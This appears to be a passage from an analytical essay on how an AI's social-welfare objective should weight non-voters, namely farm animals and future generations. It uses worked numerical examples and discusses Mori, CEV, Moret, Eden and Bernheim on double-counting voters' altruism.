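Mori's proof relies on a similar consistency. For each person, the ratio of Alice to Bob times the ratio of Bob to Cleo equals the ratio of Alice to Cleo, and the same must hold for society. The other conditions then determine how much one person can change the result. If all three people multiply their ratios by 8, society's ratio must also be multiplied by 8. Since they all have the same influence, one person doing this alone can only double society's ratio.

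Mori acknowledges that a society that sets its weights this way inherits its members' prejudices, and that a person with many friends may count for more than a lonely one. Relative utilitarianism has the same problem. He adds that if the rule roughly describes how democracies already compare people, this is a reason to have courts and constitutions that respond less directly to people's preferences.

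The rule can also break the Pareto principle, even though nobody in this model is paternalistic. Mori gives an example in which three people give everyone's welfare full weight, except that the second and third give each other's a weight of ⅛. The geometric means are 1 for the first person and ½ for each of the others. Suppose a policy lowers the first person's welfare by 11 and raises the others' by 10 each. The first person values it at −11 + 10 + 10 = 9, and each of the others at −11 + 10 + 1.25 = 0.25, so all three want it. Society's total is −11 + 5 + 5 = −1, so the rule rejects the policy.

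### Adapting the theorems to hens

Hens submit no preferences, so the AI needs something else to defer to. The designer could use evidence about what hens choose and how they fare, and treat h as the herd's self-regarding utility. If she then lists the herd as one more individual, sovereignty requires the AI to help the herd whenever it can do so without changing any voter's life. For example, if freeing caged hens changed no voter's life, the AI would have to free them even if every voter believed that hens belong in cages. If she gives sovereignty only to the voters, the same proof does not restrict the herd's term, which could be zero or even negative.

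Listing the herd as an individual doesn't remove the double counting, though. The uncorrected objective, Σsᵢ + 6h, is also a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities, so it satisfies sovereignty, as Σsᵢ + h does. Under the first theorem, the AI couldn't give hens a meadow view they don't care about just because voters like the idea, but it could put any positive weight on what is good for the hens, so the designer still has to choose that weight.

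She could take it from the voters with Mori's second theorem, but the herd has no ballot of its own. Suppose there are three voters, and each gives herself a weight of 4 and gives the herd and each other voter a weight of 1. To compare two parties, the AI takes the geometric mean of the ratios between the weights that each voter gives them. For two voters, the ratios are 4, ¼ and 1, so their biases cancel out. For the herd and Alice, her ratio is ¼ and the other two are 1, so the mean is about 0.63. A fourth ballot from a herd equally biased towards itself would restore the mean to 1. Without it, the herd counts for 37% less than a voter, although every voter gives it the same weight as the other voters. With a million voters, this shortfall almost disappears, because only one of the million ratios is below 1.

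Indifferent voters cause a bigger problem. If nine voters have a ratio of 1 and the tenth has a ratio of one ten-billionth, the ordinary average is 0.9 but the geometric mean is 0.1. A single ratio of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, no matter how many other people care. Mori's assumption that everyone cares a little about everyone rules out zeros among people, but 29% of the participants in Lusk and Norwood's auction bid nothing for the hens. A designer could replace the zeros with a small number, but the herd's weight would depend heavily on which number she chose. With 29% of voters at 0.001 and the rest at 1, the herd's weight is about 0.13, and it drops to about 0.02 if the 29% are at 0.000001 instead.

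Sovereignty also restricts the social ranking less when the AI can't change one individual's outcome alone. In Mori's example of the three houses, the axiom never applies, so any social ranking of the allocations satisfies it. The first theorem still holds if the AI can reach any possible outcome from any other by changing one individual's outcome at a time. A cage ban that always raises the price of eggs for everyone doesn't meet this condition by itself. The designer would have to include options that separate the effects, such as compensating shoppers one by one.

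Voters may also disagree about what a policy will do. Mori describes a choice between two actions in which each of two people believes the choice affects only his own prospects, and they prefer different actions. Society can't defer to both, so Mori limits sovereignty to gambles whose odds everyone agrees on. Even with this limit, society must maximise a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities, and its beliefs must combine those of its members.

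### When everyone wants what the AI rejects

For the ten voters, each with a concern of 0.5 for the herd, a policy that costs each of them 1 and gives the herd 3 is worth having. Each voter values the herd's gain at 1.5, so she gains 0.5 by her own standards. The herd gains too. But an AI that ignores the voters' concern and gives the herd a weight of 1 calculates

−10 + 3 = −7

and rejects a policy that all ten voters want and that is good for the herd.

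*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) describes the Pareto principle as the mildest efficiency requirement one can impose, because it excludes only outcomes that everyone would rather abandon. The AI violates the principle here by choosing to do nothing when everyone would prefer a different outcome.

Each voter supports the policy because she compares the herd's whole gain with only her own share of the cost. If each voter also had a concern of 0.5 for the other nine, she would subtract another 4.5 for their losses and oppose the policy.

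*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* has a similar example about a family. Two parents consider buying a toy that would add 10 to their child's welfare. Each parent would pay half the price, which would lower that parent's welfare by 9. Each parent cares equally about their own welfare and the child's, but not at all about the other parent's. Both parents and the child want the toy, yet buying it would lower the family's total welfare by 8.

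The primer also lists two conditions under which a choice that everyone supports can't lower total welfare. The first is that only one person loses by it and nobody cares more about someone else than about themselves, because the single loser would take the whole cost into account. The second is that one of the people affected is perfectly altruistic, because that person would count everyone's losses in full and refuse to agree.

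With many voters, very little concern is enough to cause the conflict. Suppose a million voters each have a concern of 0.001, and a policy costs each of them 0.002 and gives the herd 3. Every voter gains 0.001 overall, but the AI's sum is −2,000 + 3 = −1,997, so it rejects the policy.

Someone who wants the AI to maximise welfare can defend these decisions. The policy for the ten voters takes 10 units from their lives to add 3 to the herd's, and they support it only because none of them minds what the others lose. As with the $110 million cage ban, this defence is most convincing if there is a way to help the herd that takes less from people. Another policy might give the herd the same 3 units and take only 0.2 from each voter. The AI's sum would then be −2 + 3 = 1, so it would approve. Each voter would gain 1.3 instead of 0.5, so everyone would prefer this policy too. Rejecting the original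 policy does no harm if the AI then finds the better one. If there is no better one, the herd gets nothing and every voter is worse off by her own standards. An AI that removes altruism from the votes should therefore look for alternatives before it rejects a policy that everyone supports.

### Keeping unanimity instead

Eden and Piacquadio keep the Pareto principle, so their social ranking follows people's ethical views instead. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a part about her own consumption and a part about consumption across society, and the ranking depends almost entirely on the second part.

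In the ten-voter example, if the AI gives each voter's own welfare a weight of 1 and the Pareto principle counts only the voters' preferences, the herd's weight must be exactly 5, the sum of the voters' concern. With a lower weight, the AI would reject some policies for the herd that every voter supports, and with a higher one it would adopt some that every voter opposes. So the AI can't add a direct term on top of the voters' concern without violating the principle. If the herd must also benefit before a policy counts as unanimous, any weight of 5 or more satisfies the principle. A designer who removes altruism from the votes can therefore avoid overriding unanimous wishes of this kind only if her direct term is at least as large as the altruism she removed.

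Eden and Piacquadio apply their result to inequality and find that how much people dislike income inequality among strangers places tight bounds on how strongly the social ranking may penalize inequality. They also find that if people are paternalistic about others' choices, the ranking must be paternalistic too.

The helmet law shows how strong this effect can be in a large population. If each of a million cyclists values riding without a helmet at 1 and any one stranger's wearing a helmet at only 0.00001, the strangers' helmets are together worth about 10 to each cyclist. Everyone therefore supports a law that makes all of them wear helmets. An AI that obeys the Pareto principle must approve the law, but Mori's AI must reject it, because it counts a million people who each lose 1. Mori gives up unanimity to keep sovereignty, the opposite of Eden and Piacquadio's choice.

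### Counting altruism for efficiency but not equality

Some economists take a middle position. They count people's feelings about others when they ask whether a change would be better for everyone, so they approve any change that everyone wants, whatever the reasons. But they look only at resources when they ask who has too little. A poor woman who is delighted by her neighbours' wealth still counts as poor, and a rich man made miserable by richer neighbours still counts as rich, so moving some of his resources to her makes society more equal.

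These economists prove that the two principles are compatible, and that some rankings that satisfy both don't depend on people's feelings about others. But the proof assumes that nobody is better off just because someone else has more, so people can be mildly envious but not altruistic. With mild envy, a change that everyone supports must be good for everyone's own life, because otherwise whoever gained least would object. Society can then ignore the envy without overriding a unanimous wish. Altruists, like the ten voters, can all support a change that makes each of their own lives worse, so the result doesn't extend to them.

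A designer might still try to combine the two principles by having the AI follow unanimous wishes when there are any and otherwise use the sum without altruism. With altruistic voters, this can make the AI's preferences go round in a circle. Take the policy that costs each of the ten voters 1 and gives the herd 3, and add an option that gives one voter 1, costs another voter 6 and doesn't affect the herd:

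| Option | Sum without altruism |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| One voter gains 1, another loses 6 | −5 |
| Each voter loses 1, the herd gains 3 | −7 |

One voter likes the middle option best, so the voters disagree about it and the AI uses the sum. By that measure, it prefers doing nothing to the middle option, and the middle option to the policy for the herd. But all ten voters prefer the policy for the herd to doing nothing, so the AI must also rank the policy above doing nothing, which means that whatever it chooses, it ranks another option higher.

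Fleurbaey and Van der Linden (2021), in *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare*, study a related conflict. In their model, people consume one private good and share a public good, the welfare of other species. They show that society can't treat people in an egalitarian way and also respect their unanimous preferences in every case. One solution they offer is to respect unanimity only when this doesn't lower the welfare of other species. The ten voters would then get their policy, because the herd gains from it, but society wouldn't have to respect a unanimous wish to put hens back in cages.

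This solution also has a drawback. Fleurbaey and Van der Linden find that egalitarianism among people and respect for their unanimous preferences together imply a form of dictatorship by those who care most about other species. A designer who removed altruism from the votes because it had too much influence would give the most influence to the most altruistic voters.

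## Relying on voters' altruism alone

A designer can also remove the overlap from the other side, by dropping the direct term and leaving the votes as they are. The objective is then

objective = Σsᵢ + (Σaᵢ)h

and the herd counts only as far as voters care about it. In the illustration with ten voters, its total weight falls from 6 to 5. Nothing is double-counted any more, but 5 is still five times what the designer wanted. So this correction suits a designer who is willing to let voters decide how much the herd matters. It does little for one who simply thinks the total is too high.

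### Why a designer might leave it to voters

An AI with this objective never goes against voters who unanimously support or oppose a policy. If voters are entitled to decide how their society treats animals, the designer should not add her own weight for animal welfare.

A designer whose AI only adds up votes also avoids having to choose how much each species counts. A direct welfare term that covers several species needs a weight for each of them. Carlier and Treich describe one attempt, in which Budolfson and Spears used the number of neurons in an average member of each species to estimate that a year of human life is worth about 344 years of mammal life or 10,700 years of fish life. Carlier and Treich also cite an estimate of about a quadrillion fish in the world, which at that rate would count as much as 93 billion people, more than eleven times the human population. An AI that could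 affect all of these fish would give them most of the weight in its decisions, but very little if the weight per fish were somewhat lower.

Each voter still makes the comparison herself when she decides what she would give up for a fish, and she may do it badly. Carlier and Treich warn that people's valuations may depend on how familiar an animal is, how closely it is related to us and how human it seems.

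### Yudkowsky's defence of human votes

CEV, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further, relies on voters' altruism alone to protect non-voters. Part of Arbital's defense is that if animals matter, and nearly everyone would see this after enough thought, then people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals and may even give them votes. Yudkowsky replies that if people would not come to that view, the view wasn't right in the first place.

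The last step depends on his theory of morality, in which "right" refers to what the person using the word would want after learning and reflecting more. If someone thinks a hen's pain is bad regardless of what humans would conclude about it, they have no reason to accept that step.

Yudkowsky also recognizes that two of his reasons for leaving animals out could justify leaving out most people. The project's contributors might be wrong to include everyone else, just as people might be wrong to think that animals matter. Other people's extrapolated wishes might also be as horrifying as those of animals. His case therefore rests mainly on fairness among people who could otherwise fight over the AI. He calls "Everyone alive gets a vote" a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. This argument doesn't cover hens, because they don't fund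 the project or get angry when it excludes them.

Babies don't either, and Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that babies will live in the future the AI creates, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons apply equally to hens.

His expectation that a small group of strong objectors could protect animals depends on how little everyone else would lose. Suppose 5 voters out of 100 each value a ban on harming animals at 10, and the other 95 each lose 0.1 from it. The ban wins by 50 to 9.5. If the 95 each lose 1 instead, it loses by 95 to 50. Yudkowsky has the first case in mind. That is reasonable for a future in which a superintelligence provides for people, but an AI that advises on egg farming today faces something closer to the second case, because cages do make eggs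 cheaper. (He also conceded in 2023 that one bargaining rule meant to protect strong minorities would give far too much power to people who want to do harm.)

### Would reflection make people care more?

If reflection widens people's concern, professional ethicists should care more about animals than others do. Carlier and Treich cite a survey by Rust and Schwitzgebel in which 60% of ethicists thought eating the meat of mammals was bad to some degree, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. The ethicists also ate less meat. A later study in German-speaking countries found a similar pattern.

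This is only mildly encouraging for defenders of CEV. People who already care about animals may be more likely to become ethicists, and 40% of the ethicists had thought about morality for years without reaching that conclusion. Reflection as thorough as CEV requires might lead more people to it, but nobody has been able to observe such reflection.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should at least correct some of voters' mistakes. Carlier and Treich describe the hypothesis that people who eat meat form convenient beliefs about how animals fare so that they feel less guilty. CEV could remove that distortion by modelling what these people would want if they knew the facts. An ordinary system that takes preferences as it finds them would keep the distortion, so the defence of CEV gives little support to relying on altruism in such a system.

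Voters may also still care about animals after reflection without caring about the animals' welfare. A commenter on *animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures* asks how anyone can be confident that no one's extrapolated wishes would include keeping parts of the Earth natural, with live, unmodified animals. Someone who loves the savannah may want lions to keep hunting there, which does not help the gazelles. Carlier and Treich similarly note that endangered species laws protect the existence of a species, not the wellbeing of its members.

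### Moret's case for including animals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has defended the indirect approach too. According to Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Russell argues that human preferences already include animals' wellbeing, so an AI less short-sighted than people might protect animals well enough. He also doubts that people should build an AI that cares about animals directly, since it would then care about them more than people do.

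Moret answers with an analogy. Suppose an AI company extrapolated only the wishes of its chief executive, or only those of men. After enough reflection, the executive or the men might turn out to care about everyone equally, but nobody would accept either plan if the AI could include all of humanity instead, because everyone else's interests would depend on the goodwill of those included. A human-only CEV would make animals' interests depend on human goodwill in the same way.

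Moret thinks animals would be in a worse position than excluded humans, because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and a chief executive resembles other humans far more than humans resemble hens. People also already cause enormous suffering on factory farms for the sake of taste, a benefit Moret considers almost negligible. He argues that if men had treated women that way, we would trust a men-only CEV even less.

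His main worry is suffering on an astronomical scale. A civilisation with a very powerful AI might spread wildlife to other planets or run detailed simulations that contain suffering minds. These victims would be easier to create and neglect than humans, because copying digital minds may take few resources, wild animals suffer even if people do nothing, and people may not recognise that either is in pain.

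Moret therefore proposes Sentientist CEV, in which the AI extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings. For example, it would model a squirrel's mind, work out what the squirrel would want with greater knowledge and understanding, and count the result, all without changing the real squirrel. He wants to include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, so uncertainty about whether an animal matters would no longer be a reason to leave it out.

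New beings would join once they existed. Moret rejects the simpler rule of satisfying everyone who will exist after the AI acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of minds that are easy to please and ignore everyone else. Under his rule, the beings already included decide which new ones to create.

### The objections he answers

Yudkowsky's worry about animals' strange wishes is most serious for predators, which might want a violent world. Moret replies that their victims would have votes too. The wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, and in a catastrophe huge numbers of victims would share it.

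That reply depends on numbers and strength of feeling, and both could create problems elsewhere. If each of a quadrillion fish had the same vote as a person, there would be about 125,000 fish votes for every human one. Moret doesn't say how much a fish's wishes should count compared with a person's, so a designer who adopted his proposal would need a scale for comparing them, which she could avoid by relying on voters' altruism alone.

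Another objection is that most people would vote against such a system. Moret answers that democracy should give a say to everyone a decision affects, including animals. He adds that if Yudkowsky thinks it would be unkind to exclude powerless people, he should think the same about excluding powerless animals. A third objection, from Roman Yampolskiy, is that CEV would replace existing people with enhanced versions of themselves. Moret replies that the AI changes only its models of their minds, and that any real enhancement could be gradual enough for each individual to survive it.

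Moret claims only that there are strong reasons for including animals, which other reasons may outweigh, so he still doesn't conclude that anyone should build this system. An AI designed to value digital minds might create many of them and fail to detect their suffering, or an error might make it pursue the opposite of its goal. Either accident could be worse than the same mistake in an AI that cared only about humans. If some of the people in charge strongly preferred a human-only CEV, pushing to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

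### A coalition or a moral circle

Similar arguments came up in the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, a forum post about making AI good for all sentient beings. Its author had assumed that an AI aligned with humans would benefit animals because humans care about them, but came to fear that it would ignore shrimp, insects and animals on factory farms.

When one commenter objected that CEV takes its values only from humans, another replied that this confused morality with game theory, because who gets a vote in CEV depends on whose cooperation the builders need, and they don't need animals' cooperation. The second commenter added that animals will get their share of the future through the voters who care about them. Another participant pointed out that if vegans can insist on votes for animals, others can insist on votes for their ancestors or for God, and nobody will agree on anything.

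This is a persuasive account of how people might avoid a fight over AI, but it fits awkwardly with giving everyone an equal vote. A critic in the same discussion said that a real bargain would probably give heads of state and employees of AI companies far more influence than other people. If the builders should resist that because it is unfair, they are relying on fairness as well as the need for cooperation, and an advocate for hens can appeal to fairness too.

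The participants also disagreed about timing. One wanted to leave the question of animals until people are wiser, since there was no need to decide it irreversibly now. Another answered that it may be too late by then, because animals could gain votes only if the human voters gave them some. Waiting is safer if people are likely to become more generous, but if they aren't, the animals have no way to correct the decision.

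### Whether animals with votes count twice

The overlap remains in Moret's proposal. The AI extrapolates all of each person's wishes, including her concern for animals, and then adds the animals' own wishes. Moret objects to making human concern the only way animals count, not to counting that concern.

CEV is based on agreement rather than a simple sum of utilities, so the proposal implies no particular total weight. But suppose a designer turned it into a sum, with the ten voters from before and the herd as an eleventh voter that cares only about itself. The voters' altruism would give the herd's welfare a weight of 5, and the herd's own vote would add 1, for a total of 6. Adding a direct term of 1 instead would give the same total, but here the herd, like Dworkin's swimmers, has its own vote as well as the support of others.

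Extrapolation might reduce the overlap. Moret says that the extrapolated voters would understand how the system works, so they would know that the hens had votes. A person who only wanted the hens to be represented could then use her influence on something else, but one who wanted the hens to do as well as possible would have no reason to do so. Moret doesn't discuss this possibility, and a designer who wanted to rely on it would have to find out which kind of concern people have.

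### Carlier and Treich on valuing animals directly

Besides telling the story about the aliens, Carlier and Treich use economists' own principles to argue that animals should be valued directly. Economists usually judge policies by their consequences for welfare. The utilitarian philosophers who shaped that tradition thought that animals' suffering counted, because they cared whether a being could suffer, not whether it could reason. Economists kept the method but generally left out animals. Carlier and Treich found only 32 papers on animal welfare, animal rights or speciesism in 50 leading economics journals, compared with 290 on meat.

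They don't think adding altruism to the usual models is enough. They quote the economist Steven McMullen, who finds that doing so makes little difference in practice and has little ethical force for anyone who doubts that only humans count. This objection is one of principle, so evidence that voters are kind wouldn't resolve it. A designer who believes that hens matter in themselves has a reason to include them even if voters' altruism happens to give them the right weight today.

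An early model by Blackorby and Donaldson gives humans and farm animals equal weight. It shows that including a direct term for animals' welfare doesn't guarantee them good lives, because people benefit from eating animals and feeding the animals better takes more grain. Depending on the circumstances, the best outcome in the model may be a vegetarian society with no farm animals, or one that eats a lot of meat from animals with minimal welfare. A tax on meat would reduce the number of animals without improving their lives, so a government that wanted better lives for them might have to regulate how farmers treat them.

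As Carlier and Treich describe that model, people get utility from eating animals, not from caring about them, so there is no altruism to count twice. Carlier and Treich contrast the direct and indirect approaches but give no rule for an objective that contains both. Their argument supports having a direct term, but the designer still has to decide whether it should replace the voters' concern or be added to it.

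### Popular animals and unknown ones

Without a direct term for its welfare, an animal's protection depends on its popularity with voters. Suppose an AI has enough money to turn a bad year into a good one for either one dog or 50,000 farmed fish, and that this adds one unit of welfare per animal. The voters' combined concern gives each unit a weight of 1,000 for a dog and 0.01 for a fish. The dog's gain then counts for 1,000 and the fish's combined gain for 500, so the AI helps the dog.

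A direct weight of 1 per unit for every animal would reverse the decision, with totals of 1,001 for the dog and 50,500 for the fish. Weights based on neurons would add only about 0.003 for the dog and 4.7 for all the fish, so the dog would still win easily. To change the result, the designer would have to give a fish's welfare a direct weight of more than about a hundredth of a voter's. So a direct term protects unpopular animals only if she judges that they matter a good deal, and voters may disagree.

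Popularity can also change without any change in the animals. If a successful film made people twice as fond of octopuses, the weight given to octopuses' welfare would double, and it would fall again when people lost interest. Even voters who want to be fair have little information about many animals. Carlier and Treich cite estimates of the world's reptile population that range from 100 billion to 10 trillion, and say biologists seem to have put little effort into counting wild animals.

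Relying on voters works better if some of them care about animals on principle. Suppose none of a million voters has heard of a certain deep-sea worm, but 1% of them would each give up 0.001 units of their own welfare to give one unit to any creature that can suffer. If the worm can suffer, those 10,000 people together give it a weight of 10, which is ten times the weight a voter gives her own welfare. A survey limited to named species would record the worm's weight as zero. A designer who drops the direct term should therefore ask voters what they think any suffering creature is owed, as well as how they feel about dogs and hens. To apply their answers, the AI would have to judge which creatures can suffer, and how much.

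## Counting people who are not yet born

Future people are also non-voters, but unlike hens, they will have preferences of their own, and most will care about their children and grandchildren. A hen's direct term covers only the hen's life, but if the direct term for a woman born in 2060 covers everything she will want, it includes what she will want for her daughter, who probably has a direct term as well.

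Economists have argued about both channels in debates over climate policy. The altruism channel matches an approach associated with William Nordhaus, which, as Eden explains, gives future people weight because people today care about them. The direct term matches the approach Nicholas Stern takes, which holds that future people deserve consideration regardless of how much people today care about them.

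### How one grandchild counts three times

In this illustration, all generations are the same size, and no policy changes how many people are born or who they are. Generation 0 is alive today. Let sₜ be how well generation t's own lives go, and Vₜ its total utility, which also includes its concern for later generations. Each generation values the next one's total utility at half the value of its own welfare:

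Vₜ = sₜ + 0.5Vₜ₊₁

Millner (2016), in *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism*, shows what such concern implies for distant descendants. V₁ includes 0.5V₂, which includes 0.25V₃, and so on, so

V₀ = s₀ + 0.5s₁ + 0.25s₂ + 0.125s₃ + …

Living people therefore value their grandchildren a quarter as much as themselves, even though the formula includes only their children. If the AI counted only living voters, it would use these weights.

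Now suppose the designer adds a direct term for each future generation's total utility, and gives each generation 0.9 times the direct weight of the one before:

objective = V₀ + 0.9V₁ + 0.81V₂ + 0.729V₃ + …

She may think that this gives the grandchildren a weight of about 0.81. The table shows how much weight each generation's own welfare actually receives, and from whose utility:

| Source of the weight | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 |
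|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of generation 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Utility of generation 1 | | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.113 |
| Utility of generation 2 | | | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.203 |
| Utility of generation 3 | | | | 0.729 | 0.365 |
| Utility of generation 4 | | | | | 0.656 |
| Total weight | 1 | 1.4 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.40 |

The grandchildren's welfare gets a weight of 0.25 from living voters, 0.45 from their own parents' future concern and 0.81 from their own lives, for a total of 1.51. The AI would therefore take 1.5 units of welfare from the living to give the grandchildren one unit. The voters would have given up only 0.25 units and the designer 0.81, which add up to 1.06. The other 0.45 comes from the grandchildren's parents, who don't exist yet and whose concern for their children is included in the direct term.

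Each generation's total weight is half the previous generation's total plus its own direct weight, so generation 3 gets 0.5 × 1.51 + 0.729 = 1.48. The totals then fall slowly, and generation 8 is the first to have less weight than the living.

The example also assumes that every generation is equally generous. Millner points out that parents may not share their descendants' views. Suppose a voter values the next generation at 0.8, but the average person in every generation values the next at 0.5. If she assumes that her children will be as generous as she is, she values her grandchildren at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If she respects what the next generation will actually want, she values them at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In that case, an AI that extrapolated from her concern for her children would overestimate her concern for later generations.

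### Why the AI is more patient than parents

In 2007, the economists Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning published a model that combines parents' altruism with a direct weight on future generations. The imaginary planner who chooses policy in the model gives the future more weight than the parents do. Eden explains why using only two generations. The children's total weight is their parents' concern for them plus the direct weight, or 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 in the illustration. Any direct weight above zero puts the total above the 0.5 that the parents give them.

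The same disagreement appears in *Intergenerational Altruism and Social Welfare* (Bernheim 1987), which is about what parents leave to their children. Suppose a mother has set aside money for her son until one more dollar would be worth 1 unit of welfare to her if she kept it and 2 to him if she gave it. She values his 2 units at 1, so she has no reason to give more. An AI that counts her utility and also gives his a weight of 0.9 calculates no net change for her and a weighted gain of 1.8 for him, so it transfers another dollar.

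If a planner transfers a dollar from a parent to her child, she can cancel the transfer by leaving the child a dollar less. Bernheim's planner therefore has to keep transferring money until parents leave nothing, after which further transfers make the children richer. The planner could subsidise bequests instead, but would have to adjust the subsidy to each family's altruism. So an AI that gives future people extra weight can't assume that voters will provide for them as before.

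Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, apply the argument to a single life. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant job last week than do it this evening. They care less about the past than about the present, just as they care less about the future, so a retired woman may wish that she had saved more at thirty. Caplin and Leahy treat her younger and older selves as separate individuals. They call counting only her present wishes a "dictatorship of the present", and show that a planner who gives her later selves any weight will be more patient than she is. With conventional estimates of impatience, the planner values all the years of her life equally if the view she will hold in each future year gets only a twentieth of the weight of her current view.

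Caplin and Leahy also consider whether this counts the same pleasure several times. If she enjoys a holiday in advance, while she is there and again in memory, she enjoys it three times, and the planner should count all three. But if only the holiday itself gives her pleasure, her earlier preferences about it are a judgement, not a further benefit. In that case, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues argue that the planner should count only the selves who have the experiences. Caplin and Leahy object that public decisions would then be unrelated to how people make their own.

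Whether the AI adds up preferences or happiness matters more for future generations than for holidays, because a woman never learns how her distant descendants fare. Her concern for them counts in full if the AI adds up preferences, but loses most of its weight if the AI adds up happiness.

### A plan the AI will not keep

Bernheim shows that a planner who combines the two channels will usually want to abandon its own plans. Suppose a project would cost generation 1 one unit and give generation 2 0.8 units. Today the AI uses the weights 1.4 and 1.51, so it calculates

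−1.4 + 0.8 × 1.51 = −0.19

and plans to reject the project. By the time generation 1 has to pay, generation 0 has died. If the AI now ignores the dead and starts again with generation 1 as the living, the weights are 1 and 1.4:

−1 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.12

The AI approves the project, although nobody has learned anything new. It counts the living generation's welfare only through that generation's concern for itself, but it counts later generations' welfare both directly and through the concern of earlier people. When generation 1 becomes the living generation, it loses the extra weight that came from its parents' concern.

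Bernheim says the planner is tempted to ignore the preferences of the dead, on the theory that "what previous (deceased) generations don't know can't hurt them". A planner who foresees this temptation will make today's choices partly to restrain itself later. One solution is a constitution or some other commitment to keep respecting people's preferences after they die. But Bernheim notes that a planner who will respect the dead in the future should also respect those who have already died, which changes all the weights.

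### Counting the dead

Suppose the AI counts the total utility of every past generation. The direct weights rise by the same proportion going back as they fall going forward, so generation −1 gets 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The dead can't gain anything for themselves, but they cared about their descendants. Generation 0's welfare now gets 1 from its own utility, 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 from its parents', 0.31 from its grandparents' and so on. The sum is

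1 + 5/9 + (5/9)² + … = 2.25

Every later generation has the same line of ancestors behind it, so generation t gets a total weight of 2.25 × 0.9ᵗ. Multiplying every weight by 2.25 doesn't change how the AI ranks outcomes, so the ranking is the same as if nobody cared about their descendants and the AI gave each generation's own welfare a weight of 0.9ᵗ.

Bernheim found in 1987 that private altruism, if it is not too strong, stops affecting how the planner weighs generations against each other once the planner counts enough past generations. Eden extends the result to populations that change in size and to people who care about their ancestors. Her explanation is that altruism favours nobody if ancestors love everyone equally. Parents' concern raises their children's weight, but the grandparents' concern has already raised the parents' weight in the same way.

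The result holds only if the planner gives future generations enough weight. Here, the designer's 0.9 must exceed the parents' 0.5. If she chose 0.4, each more distant ancestor would add more to the sum, and it would grow without limit. If there were a first generation, the sum would be finite, but the weights would eventually fall by half with each generation, as the parents wanted, and her 0.4 would no longer matter.

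If parents care about each child equally however many they have, Eden's result holds whatever happens to the population. If parents care less about each child when they have more children, it holds exactly only when the population grows or shrinks at a constant rate. When growth slows, later children have fewer siblings, so their parents care more about each of them and altruism again favours the future.

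This explains the different wording of her two abstracts. In June 2024, Eden wrote that altruism has "no effect on the social ranking" when population growth is constant, and negligible effects given humanity's actual growth. In the July abstract, she claims only "negligible effects" and adds that the planner must put sufficient weight on future generations. The June claim of "no effect" is exact but omits this condition. The July claim is an approximation for a population whose growth rate changes slowly.

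To check the approximation, Eden used past population figures and projections and assumed 25 years per generation. The discount rate is the speed at which the planner's weights fall over time. Leaving altruism out changed the correct rate by at most 0.01 percentage points a year for a planner who values all generations equally, and by at most 0.15 points for one who discounts future generations by 10% a year.

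### When every voter is alive

An AI that takes votes only from living people, as CEV does, doesn't meet Eden's main assumption, because it leaves out the dead. If the designer adds a direct term for future people's total utility to such an AI, the weights are 1, 1.4 and 1.51, as in the table, and the cancellation doesn't happen.

Eden also calculated that, when past generations are left out, ignoring altruism makes the discount rate 0.25 percentage points too high over 25 years and 0.07 points too high over a century for the planner who values all generations equally. For the planner who discounts by 10% a year, the errors are 2 points and 1 point. These figures use an estimate that parents value their children's lifetime welfare at only 0.067 times their own, which Eden admits may seem low. If that value were 0.5, as in the illustration, the error over the first generation would be about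 1.8 points a year, even though the designer's own discount rate is only about 0.4% a year.

The error in the yearly discount rate shrinks over long periods, but distant generations can still get much more weight than the designer intended. In the illustration, she meant to give generation 20 a weight of 0.12, but it gets 0.27, which is 2.25 times as much. The weights after it fall by almost exactly 10% per generation, as she intended, so the AI compares distant generations with one another correctly but gives all of them more than twice the intended weight relative to the living. Spread over 500 years, the difference is only 0.16 percentage points a year, so someone who checked only the discount rate could easily miss it. With Eden's estimate of parental concern and equal weights for all generations, the excess would be only about 7%.

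A designer could count the dead on purpose. Eden argues that this is unavoidable if the AI adds up preferences, because counting what people wanted for themselves but not what they wanted for others can violate the Pareto principle. If the AI adds up happiness, the case for counting the dead depends on promises. A grandfather may be happier because he trusts the AI's promise to look after his grandchildren. Breaking that promise after his death can't hurt him, but voters who expect the AI to break such promises can't have the same peace of mind. Eden gives an example in which a norm of honouring the dead's wishes makes every period better, but says that in other cases it makes some periods better and others worse.

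A new AI never promised anything to people who died before anyone built it, so the argument from promises gives it no reason to count them. The AI would start with the present generation, which again leads to 1, 1.4 and 1.51. So Eden's result helps such an AI only if its designer thinks the preferences of the long dead should still count for their own sake.

### Concern for other people's grandchildren

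So far, each generation has acted as one family. *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje, 2022) studies people who also care about other families' descendants. When a couple saves for their children, neighbours who care about those children benefit too, but the couple has no reason to take that into account. As a result, each family saves less than they would all like.

Suppose each family puts a weight of 0.4 on the total welfare of its own children and a combined weight of 0.1 on that of everyone else's. In Nesje's model, a society with very many such families saves 40% of its wealth, although everyone would be better off by their own standards if they all saved 50%. Nordhaus's calibration infers people's concern for the future from how they save, so it leaves out the 0.1 they put on other families' children.

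Nesje calculates how much this could matter. Nordhaus used a discount rate of 1.5% a year for future wellbeing. If concern for other families' descendants adds 10% to the altruism inferred from people's savings, the efficient rate, which is the one people would choose together, falls to 1.2%. If it adds 20%, the rate falls to 0.9%. These lower rates raise the weight on wellbeing a century from now by 34% and 81%. The 10% and 20% are assumptions, though surveys and experiments suggest that people care about future generations beyond their own families.

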